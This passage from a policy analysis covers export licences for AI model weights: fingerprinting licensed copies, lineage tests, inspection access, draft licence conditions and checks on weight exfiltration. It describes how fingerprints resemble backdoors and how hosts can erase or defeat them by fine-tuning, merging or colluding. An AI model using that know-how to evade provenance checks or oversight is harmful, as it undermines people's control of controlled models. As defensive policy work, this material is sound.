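| Model trained much further | Forbidden once all further training passes 25 per cent of the original operations | Lineage test for ancestry, training logs for the amount |
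| Model trained on the licensed model's outputs | Forbidden | Records of training data, supported by tests of behaviour |

### Marking the copy

If an exporter licenses identical copies of a model to five companies and a stolen copy turns up, the exporter cannot tell from the file which company lost it. The exporter can avoid this by giving each company's copy a different harmless peculiarity, or copy mark. Researchers usually call such a mark a fingerprint. It differs from a watermark, which *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) defines as a signal in the text that a model writes.

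Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, describe how to make marks in large numbers. Each mark is a prompt paired with a reply that the marked model gives and other models rarely do. To write a prompt, they pick one of the 10,000 most common English words and have a language model produce a sentence starting with it, 16 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). They give this prompt to the model they want to mark and rank every possible next token by probability. They skip the most likely tokens, which together account for 80 per cent of the probability, and pick one of the next three at random. The reply is therefore sensible but uncommon, and on average the original model would have given it 1.4 per cent of the time. In one of their examples, the prompt is about the vital role of proteins, and the marked model continues with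 "as enzymes in the body".

Finally, they train the model on all the pairs until it reproduces them. Training on odd replies can damage a model, so after each step they pull every weight most of the way back towards its original value w₀:

w ← 0.25 × w(trained) + 0.75 × w₀

They also mix in ordinary text written by the unmarked model, which makes up a quarter of the training material.

A model can hold many marks if the replies are chosen well. When researchers pair ordinary sentences with random replies, the model gets noticeably worse after about 256 marks. Prompts made of random words do less harm, but a company running the model can easily filter them out. Nasery and colleagues put 24,576 marks into a Llama model with 8 billion weights without a significant drop in its average score on six standard tests. Earlier schemes had stopped at about 100. Marked models from three families lost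 around 5 per cent of their score. Nobody in this work marked a model near the Operator's size. A bigger model can presumably hold at least as many marks, but the exporter would have to check.

An exporter needs many marks because inspections use them up. Once an inspector types a prompt into a machine that the Operator controls, the Operator may have recorded it, so it is safest not to reuse that mark.

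### How long marks last

The Operator will fine-tune its copy, and fine-tuning erases some of the marks. Nasery and colleagues fine-tuned their marked models on Alpaca, a standard set of instructions and answers. In a model with 1,024 marks, 77 per cent survived, and in one with 8,192, a little over 60 per cent did. Adding more marks therefore lowers the proportion that survives but raises the number. More fine-tuning data erased more marks, though with diminishing effect. Fine-tuning on mathematics problems erased fewer marks than fine-tuning on Alpaca, probably because the problems look less like the prompts in the marks. A customer who wants a general office assistant may therefore erase more marks than one who wants a specialist tool.

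The exporter can also make the marks more durable at a slight loss of model quality. When the team left out the pull towards the original weights and the ordinary text, 97 per cent of 1,024 marks survived fine-tuning, but the model's test score was 58.0 instead of 61.1. Simulating a round of fine-tuning while inserting the marks raised survival to 99 per cent, with a score of 58.7. A licensed exporter might well accept that loss.

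Merging a marked model with another weakens the marks as the marked model's share falls, and the loss speeds up below half. When the team averaged the marked Llama model with an unmarked relative, 95 per cent of the marks survived when the marked model made up nine-tenths of the merge, 61 per cent at a half and 11 per cent at a fifth. Eleven per cent of 1,024 is still more than 100 marks, but a tester would need to know how many an unmarked model would match by chance before drawing a conclusion.

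Other schemes are less durable. *CTCC* (2025) found that one older scheme stopped working even when the marked model made up 80 per cent of the merge. *KinGuard* (2026) reports that two rounds of ordinary fine-tuning completely erased a scheme called Chain&Hash, and that merging quickly erased the marks of Instructional Fingerprinting, which an earlier study had judged fairly robust to merging. Each of these papers compares its own scheme with rivals, so the rankings deserve some suspicion. Because the studies disagree about merging, the exporter has good reason to test its marks on its own model, with the kind of fine-tuning the Operator plans, before relying on them.

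All of these tests involve ordinary changes made by people who weren't trying to hide anything. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) found that a determined host could defeat most of the ten mark schemes they tested, including the lead author's own, when the checker relied on outputs alone. An inspector should therefore be able to run the Operator's files on equipment the Operator doesn't control.

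### When holders combine their copies

If no two copies share a mark, two holders can compare replies, notice where their copies disagree and avoid giving those answers. Nasery and colleagues counter this by letting copies share some marks. The exporter randomly assigns each mark in a common pool to each copy with a fixed probability p. For every mark that a suspect model reproduces, the tester adds a point to each copy that carries it, and the copy with the most points is the likely source.

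In simulations with 2,048 copies, this caught coalitions of three almost every time. The pool had a little over 2,000 marks and p was 0.243, so each copy carried about 500. Any three copies share p³ of the pool, or 1.4 per cent, which is about 29 marks. The three holders can't find these marks by comparing replies, because their copies all agree on them. Each of the three scores about 29 from the shared marks, while an innocent holder's copy carries only about seven of them.

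The method identifies at least one member of the coalition but may miss the others. The pool also has to grow steeply with the size of the coalition. For K members, the proven bound grows with 2ᴷ × Kᴷ⁺¹, which is 32 for two members, 648 for three and 500,000 for five. The team doesn't think this matters much, because a coalition that runs five copies side by side pays five times as much for computing. That is fair for such a coalition, but holders could also average their copies into one file and run it at the ordinary cost.

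Evidence on averaging comes mostly from other settings. *BlackCATT* (2026) studied federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model together. It found that plain marks in each party's copy did not reliably identify the source after averaging, but marks trained against simulated averages mostly did. For image generators, *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) proposes copies that each work normally but produce an unusable model when combined. This would be very useful to an export authority because it would prevent the breach instead of tracing it, but the authority could not yet count on it for language models.

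Few companies would hold licensed weights at first, so the exporter could put many marks in each copy. For the Operator's model it might draw up a pool of 8,192 marks and give each copy a quarter of them, about 2,000. Any three copies would then have about 128 marks in common. Later schemes could make marking easier. In *Prompt2Fingerprint*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a separate program that takes a written description of a mark, such as a holder's identity and a secret prompt, and produces the needed change to the weights in one pass. They tested it on models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights and report high accuracy and robustness, with little harm to the models' other abilities. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) spreads a coded identity over a set of questions with two possible answers, so that a tester can still read the code when some answers have flipped or disappeared.

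The exporter should tell the Operator that its copy carries marks, but not what they are. The marks are made the same way as a backdoor, which is a hidden response to a secret input. An Operator that found a mark it had not been told about would have reason to wonder what else was hidden in the file.

### Features that need no marking

A tester can also use features a model already has, such as the exact probabilities it assigns to words or its internal activity patterns. This does not reduce the model's quality, and it works on models that have already left the country. *FNF* (2026) found that activity patterns still showed a shared origin after the experimenters had reordered and rescaled a model's weights, changes that defeat a simple comparison of the weights. *SetPrint* (2026) compares how two models respond to the same altered questions, so it needs only their replies.

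Every holder's copy of the model has these features, so they can't show which holder leaked a file. Many such tests also require access to the weights, as *Construction-Driven Injection* points out. Chen and colleagues object that anybody who can query a model can work out such features and then falsely claim the model as their own. With marks, the exporter can prevent this by using a secret key to pick each reply, so that nobody else could have produced the list. But that doesn't protect the Operator from a dishonest exporter, who could plant the Operator's marks in another model and blame the Operator. The authority could reduce this risk by taking its own sealed copy of the marks before export and supervising the tests.

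The Operator's licence should use both methods. Marks are better evidence if a stray copy turns up outside, but natural features are better for examining the 40 other models, because further training may have erased the marks.

### Settling the test and the threshold

Before sending the file, the exporter should deposit a set of reference measurements with the authority, including a digital digest of the exact file, which changes if anyone alters even one weight. Each holder's mark changes the weights, so each holder's file needs its own record, and the exporter should also keep the unmarked original. It should run the chosen tests on a few of its own compressed and fine-tuned versions so that inspectors know what scores to expect from a permitted derivative.

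Similarity scores are hard to interpret without comparison models. In the *FNF* experiments, the widely used similarity measure CKA gave Qwen2.5-7B a score of 0.80 against its predecessor, Qwen1.5-7B, but 0.86 against GLM4-9B, which comes from a different developer. The new measure separated them much better, with scores of 0.58 for the predecessor and 0.26 for GLM4-9B. But it also gave 0.54 and 0.46 against two smaller Qwen2.5 models, which are related to Qwen2.5-7B but are not fine-tuned copies of it. The comparison set for the Operator should therefore include independent models of similar size and design, and also the exporter's other models, especially any it has published. If one of the Operator's 40 models started legitimately from an open model by the same developer, it might appear related to the licensed one.

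The authority must also choose a threshold low enough to catch derivatives but high enough to keep false alarms rare across 40 tests. If a test wrongly flags 1 per cent of unrelated models, an honest Operator with 40 such models has about a one-in-three chance of having at least one flagged. If it wrongly flags 0.01 per cent, the chance is 0.4 per cent.

Hu and colleagues set their threshold by running the test on models they knew to be unrelated. This is sensible but requires many models. If none of n unrelated models sets off a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent would therefore take about 300 models, and there are probably far fewer than 300 independent models with a trillion weights. The authority could include smaller models to reach 300, but it would be assuming that their results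 carry over to larger ones.

Copy marks avoid this problem, because their guarantee comes from the exporter's secret random choices. In their work on scalable marks, Nasery and colleagues prove a limit on the chance of wrongly accusing an unmarked model. If the tester tries M marks, requires m matches, and the exporter chose each reply at random from k candidates, the chance is at most

exp(−(2/M) × (m − M/k)²)

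With 100 marks, 60 required matches and three candidates, the chance of a false match is at most about one in 1.5 million. If a fine-tuned copy keeps 70 per cent of its marks, and marks fade independently, it will reach 60 matches about 99 times in 100. At 100 marks a visit, the Operator's 2,000 marks would last 20 visits.

The authority should fix these choices in writing, because both sides will have a motive to argue afterwards. An exporter who has fallen out with the Operator might prefer a looser threshold, and one who wants to keep a good customer might prefer a stricter one. The licence should still leave room to change the test, because US export licences generally last four years and researchers published several of the methods described here within the past year. It could allow a new test if the authority sets the threshold on the same comparison models before anyone runs the test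 on the Operator's.

### When the duty ends

The Operator's duties should also end at some point, since inspections cost money and a model that is dangerous today may be ordinary in a few years. The Diffusion Rule's exemption for closed models weaker than the best open one is a useful precedent because BIS specified how to compare them. The comparison used an aggregate of widely used benchmarks, and exporters could either make it themselves or ask BIS for a ruling.

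The duty should end when the authority publishes a finding that a named open model has caught up with the licensed one, both on average and in the particular abilities that led to the licence. An open model could match the licensed one on average and still be much worse at finding software flaws, for example. Leaving this judgement to the exporter would be risky, and leaving it to the Operator would be worse, because either could pick the benchmarks that gave the answer it wanted. The licence should also set a date for review, perhaps after four years, so that the duty doesn't continue merely because nobody has made the comparison.

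The conditions should not end when the licence expires, because the Operator would still have the file. Nor should they end if the Operator deletes its copy and asks for release, because an inspector can't confirm that every copy is gone, and deletion wouldn't affect a forbidden model already built from the file. The Operator should still have to let inspectors test its other models until the authority's finding or the review. It should keep its training records for five years after that, so that the authority can investigate a breach from the period when the model was ahead.

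## What test access the licence must grant

If the licence only required the Operator to let inspectors test its models, the two sides could disagree about what access that meant. The Operator might offer an ordinary customer account when the authority expected to open every file on its disks. US officials could not compel it to give more. Commerce's special agents can make arrests and execute warrants in the United States, but GAO noted in 2004 that they cannot conduct investigations during post-shipment checks abroad. Inspectors can see only what the Operator and its government have agreed to show, so the authority needs that agreement before the exporter sends the weights.

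### Six levels of access

The least intrusive way to test a model is for the inspector to use the Operator's public service like any other customer. This requires nothing from the Operator, and the inspector doesn't have to announce it. But it works only for models the Operator offers to the public, and the inspector can't be sure which model is answering, because an Operator that recognised the account could send its questions to a harmless model.

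Output probabilities make the same kind of test more sensitive. A service normally shows only the tokens it generates and hides their probabilities. An inspector working from text alone would have to send the same prompt about 6,000 times to estimate a probability of 20 per cent to within one percentage point, but would need only one query if the service returned the probabilities.

Giving testers the score for every token might reveal more than the Operator expects. In a standard design, the last layer of the model turns a list of numbers into a score for each token, for example 8,000 numbers into 100,000 scores. Every set of 100,000 scores is a mixture of the same 8,000 patterns. A tester who collects somewhat more than 8,000 sets can count the patterns and learn the width of the layer, which a company may want to keep secret. Showing only the five most likely tokens would make this harder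 and should still be enough for checking copy marks.

At the next level, the Operator gives the authority a list of all its models with a hash of each file, the same kind of digest that the exporter would deposit for the licensed copy. A hash is usually 64 characters long, and nobody can recover the weights from it. An inspector cannot learn a model's ancestry from it either, since a single step of fine-tuning produces a completely different hash. The list is useful because it ties the Operator to particular files on a particular date. Hashing the licensed copy and 40 models of the same size means reading 41 terabytes, which takes about six hours at 2 gigabytes a second.

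Comparing weights directly is the best way to find out whether a model came from the licensed copy by fine-tuning, compression or merging. The Operator would load the files on its own premises, and the tester would run the comparison. Simple comparisons only require reading the files, but tests of internal activity require running the models. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would nearly fill the 1,128 gigabytes of memory in a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips. The Operator might have to set aside a few such servers for several days.

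Training and storage records are the main evidence on distillation, and the AI Diffusion Rule contains a useful precedent for keeping them. The Bureau of Industry and Security left ordinary data collection out of its count of training operations but included some text generation by models. If more than 10 per cent of a new model's training operations used unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to count the operations spent on writing that data. If the weights of the model that wrote the data were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it. A small model trained largely on a controlled model's private replies would therefore have come under control too. The Operator's licence could similarly require a record of how much of each training run used text from any one model.

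An unannounced visit is the most intrusive level of access. It is useful mainly because the inspector can compare the models running on an ordinary day with the ones on the list.

| Level of access | Question it can answer | Tests it permits | Burden on the holder | Secrets exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries through the public service | Does a publicly offered model behave like the licensed one? | Copy marks, comparison of replies | Almost none | Nothing that customers can't already see |
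| Queries with output probabilities | The same, with far fewer queries | More sensitive comparison of replies | Small | Parts of the model's design, and better material for distilling it |
| List of all models with hashes | Which files does the holder admit to having, and have they changed? | Exact matching against earlier lists | Several hours of computing for each list | Number, size and names of models |
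| Supervised comparison of weights | Does a model descend from the licensed copy? | Comparison of weights and internal activity | Staff and servers for several days | The model's design, and its weights if a tester can keep a copy |
| Training and storage records | How did the holder make a model, from what data and for whom? Where have copies gone? | Audit of logs, computing totals and data sources | Continuous record-keeping | Training methods, data and customer names |
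| Unannounced visits | Does the holder run the same models on an ordinary day? | Any of the above, on whatever is running | Disruption, with staff always on call | Other customers' work in progress |

If the authority could obtain only two of these, it should choose the list and the comparison of weights. The list stops the Operator from swapping files before a visit, and the comparison gives the strongest evidence about fine-tuned and merged models. But this would leave distillation almost unchecked, so an exporter worried mainly about distillation should give up something else and insist on the records.

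### Terms that export authorities have already used

GAO counted 54 standard conditions on Commerce licences in 2004, and officials could write others for a particular sale. A licence for chipmaking equipment might limit the feature size of the circuits the buyer could make with it, and a licence for a chemical might allow its use only in pharmaceuticals. One standard condition barred the buyer from connecting the item to a wide-area network without specific authorisation from the US government.

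The Operator sells access to its models over a network, so a flat ban on connections would make the licence useless to it. The authority could instead cap how much data leaves the machines that hold the weights. A million replies a day at 3 kilobytes each would total 3 gigabytes. Under a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need at least 100 days to send out a terabyte by that route.

BIS has more recently set a condition on weights that foreign companies train on American chips. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), exporters can seek case-by-case approval to sell chips such as the Nvidia H200 to China and Macau. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter has to verify that the buyer will not transfer weights trained on the chips to an end user not disclosed on the licence, or without authorisation from BIS. The exporter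 must have an independent laboratory test the chips before every shipment, but BIS prescribed no test for the condition on weights. It did reserve the right to check exporters' certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate", which could include a lineage test.

The fullest inspection terms were those the Diffusion Rule set for validated data-centre companies. Companies had to let the Bureau of Industry and Security review their records on request, including on site, and cooperate with its audits of their facilities. Twice a year they had to report the chips they had received and still held, and some also had to list their current customers. An accredited outside assessor had to attest to their security every year. A company that found it had breached any requirement had to notify the bureau, and one that failed to comply could lose its status. Because the bureau never enforced the rule,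 these terms are a precedent only for wording.

A licence also has to cover what happens after the sale. Morrison Foerster explains that under the November 2026 rule on chips, a licence may be needed if a data centre later starts using its chips to serve large customers headquartered in China, even if the current holder of the chips had no part in the original sale. The same approach would suit weights, since the Operator might be sold or go bankrupt while it still holds the file.

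If the authority wants to limit which of the Operator's customers can use the model, the licence needs a separate condition saying so. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the November rule narrows, but does not abolish, BIS's old position that letting foreigners use hosted software without downloading it is not an export. By the same reasoning, the Operator could probably serve the licensed model to customers in most countries without re-exporting the weights.

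Even a well-drafted condition may be removed during licensing. In 2025, Defense Department officials told GAO that BIS had removed conditions from seven licences without consulting them, although the agencies had agreed on those conditions in a formal dispute process. BIS replied that it had ultimately imposed conditions on two of the licences, and that the conditions it removed from the other five conflicted with its 2014 guidance, including some that merely repeated the exporter's assurances. The officials learned of the removals only when they looked up the old licences as precedents. BIS agreed in 2023 to refer such conflicts for discussion between the agencies, but GAO doubted that this would be enough, since the agencies had already settled the seven cases that way.

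The exporter would probably want a right to test models in its contract with the Operator, and a licensing officer could then easily delete the same right from the licence as a repetition. The agencies should agree in writing that the repetition is deliberate, because the government needs a right that does not depend on whether the exporter chooses to enforce its contract against a good customer.

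### Draft conditions for the Operator

The authority could put the following conditions in the Operator's licence. The periods and sizes are suggestions.

1. Before sending the weights, the exporter shall give the Operator these conditions in writing, in a language that its engineers use. A director of the Operator and the engineer in charge of the licensed copy shall sign them and send a copy to the authority.
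2. Every six months, the Operator shall send the authority a list of every model with more than one billion weights that it owns, trains or offers to customers, and of every adapter for such a model. For each file, the list shall give the hash, the size, the date on which the Operator made or received it, the model it came from, and the machines that store it. The Operator shall report a new model within ten days of putting it into service.
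3. Until its testing duty ends, the Operator shall keep every version of a model that it has put into service and the starting file of every training run.
4. For each training run, the Operator shall record the amount of computing, the sources of the data, the share of the operations that used text from any one AI model, and the customer. It shall also record every copy and transfer of the licensed weights and of models made from them.
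5. The authority shall give five working days' notice of a planned inspection and may make two visits a year without notice. Once it knows of an inspection, the Operator shall not delete, alter or move any model file until the inspectors have left.
6. Inspectors may choose any model file that the Operator has listed or that they find on its machines, and compare it with the licensed copy by the tests in the annex. They shall take away only the results that the annex describes.
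7. The Operator shall notify the authority 60 days before any sale or closure of its business. These conditions bind anyone who acquires the licensed copy or a model made from it.

GAO recommended written notice in 2004. The first condition adds an engineer's signature because engineers are the people most likely to break the licence by accident. They may merge two models without thinking of it as an export question.

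The list protects the authority better than a short notice period would. The Operator could send a model elsewhere and delete the original within minutes, so one day's notice would hardly be safer than five. Suppose the Operator makes a forbidden merge in March and lists it in July with a false account of its origin. If inspectors announce a visit in September, the Operator can't substitute a permitted model, because its hash would differ from the one listed. If the Operator deletes the merge, it breaks the third condition, and the authority will know which file is missing.

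The Operator could also leave the merge off the list. The main defences are unannounced visits and comparing the list with the models customers are actually using. Surprise is hard to arrange across a border, however, because inspectors may need visas and the host government will often know they are coming. An officer who lives in the country, or a local laboratory, would have a better chance of arriving unannounced.

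Keeping old versions would not cost a data-centre company much. If the Operator made a new version of all 41 models every month, at a terabyte each, it would add 492 terabytes a year, or about 25 drives of 20 terabytes. Theft is the more serious risk, because every old fine-tuned version is another nearly complete copy of the licensed weights. The Operator should keep these files encrypted and disconnected from any network, and the exporter may reasonably want to inspect that store first.

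The size limit in the second condition is a compromise. The Operator may have thousands of small models for jobs such as sorting messages, and listing them all would waste time, but a model distilled from the licensed one could also be small. A limit of one billion weights would catch most models capable enough to concern an export authority. Models of a given size are becoming more capable, so the authority should review the limit periodically.

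Customers' own models are harder to test. Companies store their models on machines they rent from the Operator, which may have no right to open their files, so the list leaves those models out. A dishonest Operator could hide a forbidden model under a friendly customer's account. The H200 rule offers a partial remedy, because BIS requires exporters to submit a list of intended remote users from China, Russia and a few other countries. The Operator could similarly list the customers who rent enough machines to run a model with a trillion weights. There would probably be few, and inspectors could ask each for permission to test.

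### Who should run the tests

BIS officers have the legal authority to inspect and to recommend a rating, but they have little technical training and many other checks to make. An officer could still help during a test by verifying hashes, checking that the Operator had loaded the files the tester chose, and recording any refusal.

A government AI institute would have staff whose job is to run and examine large models, and it would have no commercial interest in the result. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave one such institute a small role in 2025, when it allowed exporters to rely on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department about whether a model was exempt from control. But the Operator might not regard a US institute as neutral, because it would be examining a foreign company's trade secrets on behalf of the US government and may depend on the exporter's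 cooperation for its other work. An institute from a third country that both sides trust would be easier for the Operator to accept.

Under the H200 rule, BIS accepts an outside laboratory only if it is headquartered in the United States and no company from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country controls it. The laboratory must also have no financial stake in any party to the sale, gain nothing from the export except its fee, and have the skill to check the exporter's technical claims. BIS may withdraw a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason.

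These criteria would need changes for model weights. The H200 rule requires testing to take place in the United States, which makes sense for chips that are about to leave it. The same requirement would force the Operator, a foreign company, to send 40 of its own models to the country of its main competitors, so the laboratory should travel to the models instead. The H200 rule also allows a laboratory to test a representative sample of a batch, because chips of the same type are nearly alike. Sampling would not be reliable for the Operator's models, which differ from one another. If one of the 40 was forbidden, a laboratory that tested ten at random would miss it three times out of four.

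The remaining change is to require an authority to give reasons when it drops a laboratory. BIS can drop one without giving a reason, which guards against careless testing, but a laboratory that feared losing its status might hesitate to clear a company that officials already suspected. The authority should also choose the laboratory and pay it from a fee on the licence, since a laboratory that the exporter hired directly would have a reason to please the exporter.

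The exporter knows the licensed model best and holds the secret copy marks, but it competes with its customer, the Operator, which also sells models. The exporter's engineers could learn a great deal by handling the Operator's models, even if they never copied a file. The exporter's financial interest could also bias its judgement in either direction, depending on whether it wanted to keep the Operator's business. The exporter should therefore supply the reference measurements and help to interpret unclear scores, but have no access to the Operator's other models.

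The best arrangement is probably for a laboratory chosen by the authority to run tests approved by a government institute, with a BIS officer in the room. The Operator could have the right to reject one laboratory without explanation. This would be too expensive for an ordinary check on a machine tool, but the cost would be small compared with the value of a model with a trillion weights.

### Comparing models without disclosing them

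The Operator wants to keep its models secret from the exporter and foreign governments, and the exporter wants to keep its unused copy marks secret from the Operator. Many tests put only the Operator's secrets at risk, because the Operator already has the licensed copy on its disks. The inspector can hash that file, check the result against the digest in the authority's records and, if they match, use the file as the reference. This avoids carrying another terabyte of controlled weights across a border.

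The simplest method is to test on the Operator's premises and release only the result. Both sides read the test program in advance and agree on its hash. On the day of the test, the Operator copies a listed model to a machine with no network connection, and the tester checks that the file matches the list. The program compares the model with the licensed copy and prints one line containing the file's hash and either "cleared" or "flagged". The tester takes the printout, and the Operator keeps the drives.

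Forty results of this kind contain at most 40 bits of information, compared with 8 trillion bits in a one-terabyte file. A detailed report would reveal much more. Separate scores for each layer would show how many layers a model has, and scores against a range of open models might show that the Operator had built a supposedly original product on somebody else's work. This could embarrass the Operator even though it had not breached the licence. The program should therefore report only on the licensed model unless it flags something, and even then only the authority and the Operator should see the details.

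Each side also has reason to distrust the other's machine. The Operator could alter its own machine to print "cleared" every time, and a tester's machine could contain hidden storage. The tester could bring two identical servers and let the Operator choose one for the tests. The Operator's engineers could then take the other apart to look for anything suspicious. A tester who had tampered with one server would have an even chance of being caught, and one who had tampered with both would almost certainly be caught if the engineers were thorough.

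Servers with advanced chips may need their own export licence. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for some buyers headquartered in the United States. If the Operator were in one of those countries, the authority should clear the test equipment when it issues the licence for the weights. Otherwise, the first inspection could be delayed for months while the equipment licence is processed.

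Secure hardware would help most when a test involves secrets from both sides, as when a tester tries the exporter's marks on one of the Operator's models. Some processors, including recent Nvidia data-centre chips, can keep data encrypted while working on it, so that the machine's owner can't read it. The processor also measures the loaded program and signs the measurement with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The Operator sends its model and the exporter sends its marks, both encrypted. Each releases its decryption key only after checking that the signed measurement matches the agreed program. The program then prints its result, and neither side sees the other's secret.

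Both sides would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which is probably an American company, and the Operator may reasonably object to that. Whoever physically holds the machine also has the best opportunity to attack it. A model with a trillion weights would need several chips, and the connections between them would need protection too. No export authority has publicly reported using secure hardware in an end-use check, so it would be sensible to try it first on a model whose loss would matter little.

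If a neutral laboratory did the testing, the Operator and the exporter would each send it encrypted files. This avoids the argument over machines, and the laboratory can repeat a disputed test. But holding many companies' models in one place would make the laboratory an attractive target for thieves, and the Operator's government might have its own export controls on the models. For 40 large models, testing on site is probably safer and easier.

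AI companies have faced a similar problem with outside evaluators. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows the material to evaluators, who publish their conclusions. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their publications but can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

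Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, state that Anthropic had made redactions, and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also disagreed with the company publicly in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

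This is encouraging evidence that a tester can reach and publish an unwelcome conclusion without revealing a company's secrets. But Anthropic chose and invited METR, and readers have to take METR's word for much of the reasoning. An export authority that may penalise the Operator needs to see the evidence itself. The licence should let the Operator withhold details from the exporter and the public, and let the tester say publicly that the Operator has done so. The authority should receive everything about a flagged model, including its architecture, because matching layer sizes are one of the first signs that two models are related.

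### If the host state refuses entry

The authority should agree on testers' entry with the host government before it issues the licence. Under the Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security would validate data-centre companies from most countries only if their government had an arrangement with the United States. If either government ended the arrangement, the companies could lose their validation. For the Operator, the two governments should agree on visas, on the equipment that testers may bring and take home, and on whether local officials may attend. Local officials would do no harm as observers if they followed the same secrecy rules as everyone else.

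If the host government later changes its mind, the authority could ask that country's export office or AI institute to run the tests with the agreed program, much as Britain, Germany and France once checked American computers on their own territory. This would work well with a friendly government but badly with one that owned the Operator or wanted it to succeed.

The Operator could also run the tests itself on secure hardware and send the signed results abroad. A government that objects to foreign inspectors on sovereignty grounds would find this easier to accept. The authority could check the hashes of the tested files against the list, so the Operator couldn't substitute others, but no inspector would be there to look for models the Operator had left off the list.

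If the Operator and its government allow none of these, the licence needs a deadline. BIS allows 60 days before it moves towards an Unverified List entry, and the same period would suit weights. After that, the exporter should stop sending updates and technical help, and the authority should hold back other exports to the Operator, including chips. The November 2026 rule is a recent precedent for using future supply as leverage over goods already delivered. Morrison Foerster reports that it gave some data centres already serving large customers headquartered in China 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". A data-centre company has to replace its chips every few years, so this threat may worry the Operator more than losing one model would.

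The exporter could keep more direct control by encrypting the weights so that they run only on secure hardware, with a key that expires every month. If the tests stopped, the exporter would stop renewing the key. This is the only option here that could disable the licensed copy without the Operator's help, but it has serious drawbacks. Fine-tuning would be harder, an ordinary technical failure could cut off the Operator's customers, and anyone who broke the hardware's protection even once could keep the weights permanently.

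The authority should distinguish between an Operator that refuses a test and one whose government forbids it. An honest Operator blocked by its government can protect itself by continuing to file its lists and keep its old versions. If inspectors gain access a year later, they can then test the same files they would have tested on time.

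## Checking whether the licensed copy has left the holder

Before testing any of the Operator's 40 other models, inspectors should examine the licensed copy and everything that has had access to it. They can confirm within an hour that the file is there, but finding out whether another copy exists elsewhere is much harder. For that, they depend on records the Operator kept before they arrived and on the copy mark in any file that turns up outside.

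### Matching the files

Developers usually split a model with a trillion weights into many files. The exporter can list the hash of every file in a manifest and put one digital signature on the whole list. OpenSSF, an industry group for software security, has published a format that covers the weights and supporting files such as configuration settings. The inspector checks the signature, hashes each file on the Operator's disks and compares the hashes with those in the manifest.

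If every hash matches, the files checked are bit for bit the ones the exporter sent, since nobody knows how to construct a different file with the same hash. They are also the Operator's copy, because the exporter marked each holder's copy differently. But a match doesn't rule out that the files have been copied elsewhere, because a duplicate on a drive in another country would have the same hashes.

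A hash mismatch can occur without a breach. Engineers often save weights in a different file format, which changes every file hash but not the weights themselves. The exporter can allow for this by also recording a hash of each layer's weights, taken in a fixed order. If those hashes don't match either, the inspector may be looking at a fine-tuned or compressed version in the wrong folder, and can check whether its hash is on the Operator's own list.

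### Machines, people and logs

The inspector should then independently work out which machines can read the weights. The storage system's permissions show which accounts and machines have access, and the backup software's schedule shows where it sends copies. Both should match the list the Operator filed, and the listed machines should be in the racks where the Operator said they were.

Access by people is easier to check if the Operator requires two people to approve it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting models against the most capable state attackers, requires this for critical operations on weights. An inspector could pick 20 accesses at random from the log, ask to see both approvals for each, and interview a few of the people who gave them.

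The inspector should be able to trace each log entry to something they can see. A backup entry should lead to a stored file with a listed hash, and a transfer entry should lead to a machine on the list. The same applies to the fine-tuned versions that the licence requires the Operator to keep.

An Operator could rewrite its logs before a visit. If it sent the authority a hash of each day's log at midnight, a log altered later would no longer match its hash. The hash would disclose nothing about the Operator's customers. An entry falsified before midnight would still match, so the inspector also needs to compare the logs with other records.

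| What the inspector finds | Possible innocent cause | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Hours or days missing from a log | A failed disk or new logging software | The fault report, and the network equipment's own counters for the same hours |
| A machine with access that is not on the list | A replacement for a broken server | Repair and purchase records, and hashes of every model file on it |
| A listed version that has gone | Staff clearing space | The deletion record, any backup, and the name of whoever approved it |
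| More outgoing data than the customers' replies account for | Fault reports sent to a supplier | A breakdown by hour and destination |
| Attestation reports that stop or change | A driver or firmware update | The update record and a fresh report |

Deleting a version early breaks the licence whatever the reason. The other findings are ambiguous on their own, because data centres do lose logs and replace servers. The inspector should be much more suspicious if a gap in the log, an unlisted machine and a missing version all date from the same week.

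### Outgoing traffic

A complete copy of the weights is 8 trillion bits and would cross a 10-gigabit-per-second line in about 800 seconds. Even on an unannounced visit, inspectors will see only that day's traffic. The Operator's traffic logs and limits therefore have to be working on the day the weights arrive.

The size of the weight file still helps with this check. In its 2024 study of weight security, RAND assumes that models of several terabytes are easier to protect because unauthorised copying is easier to notice or prevent. *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes limits Anthropic placed in 2025 on traffic leaving the systems that hold its weights. Anthropic called the limits preliminary and reported that setting them had forced it to understand how data was leaving its systems.

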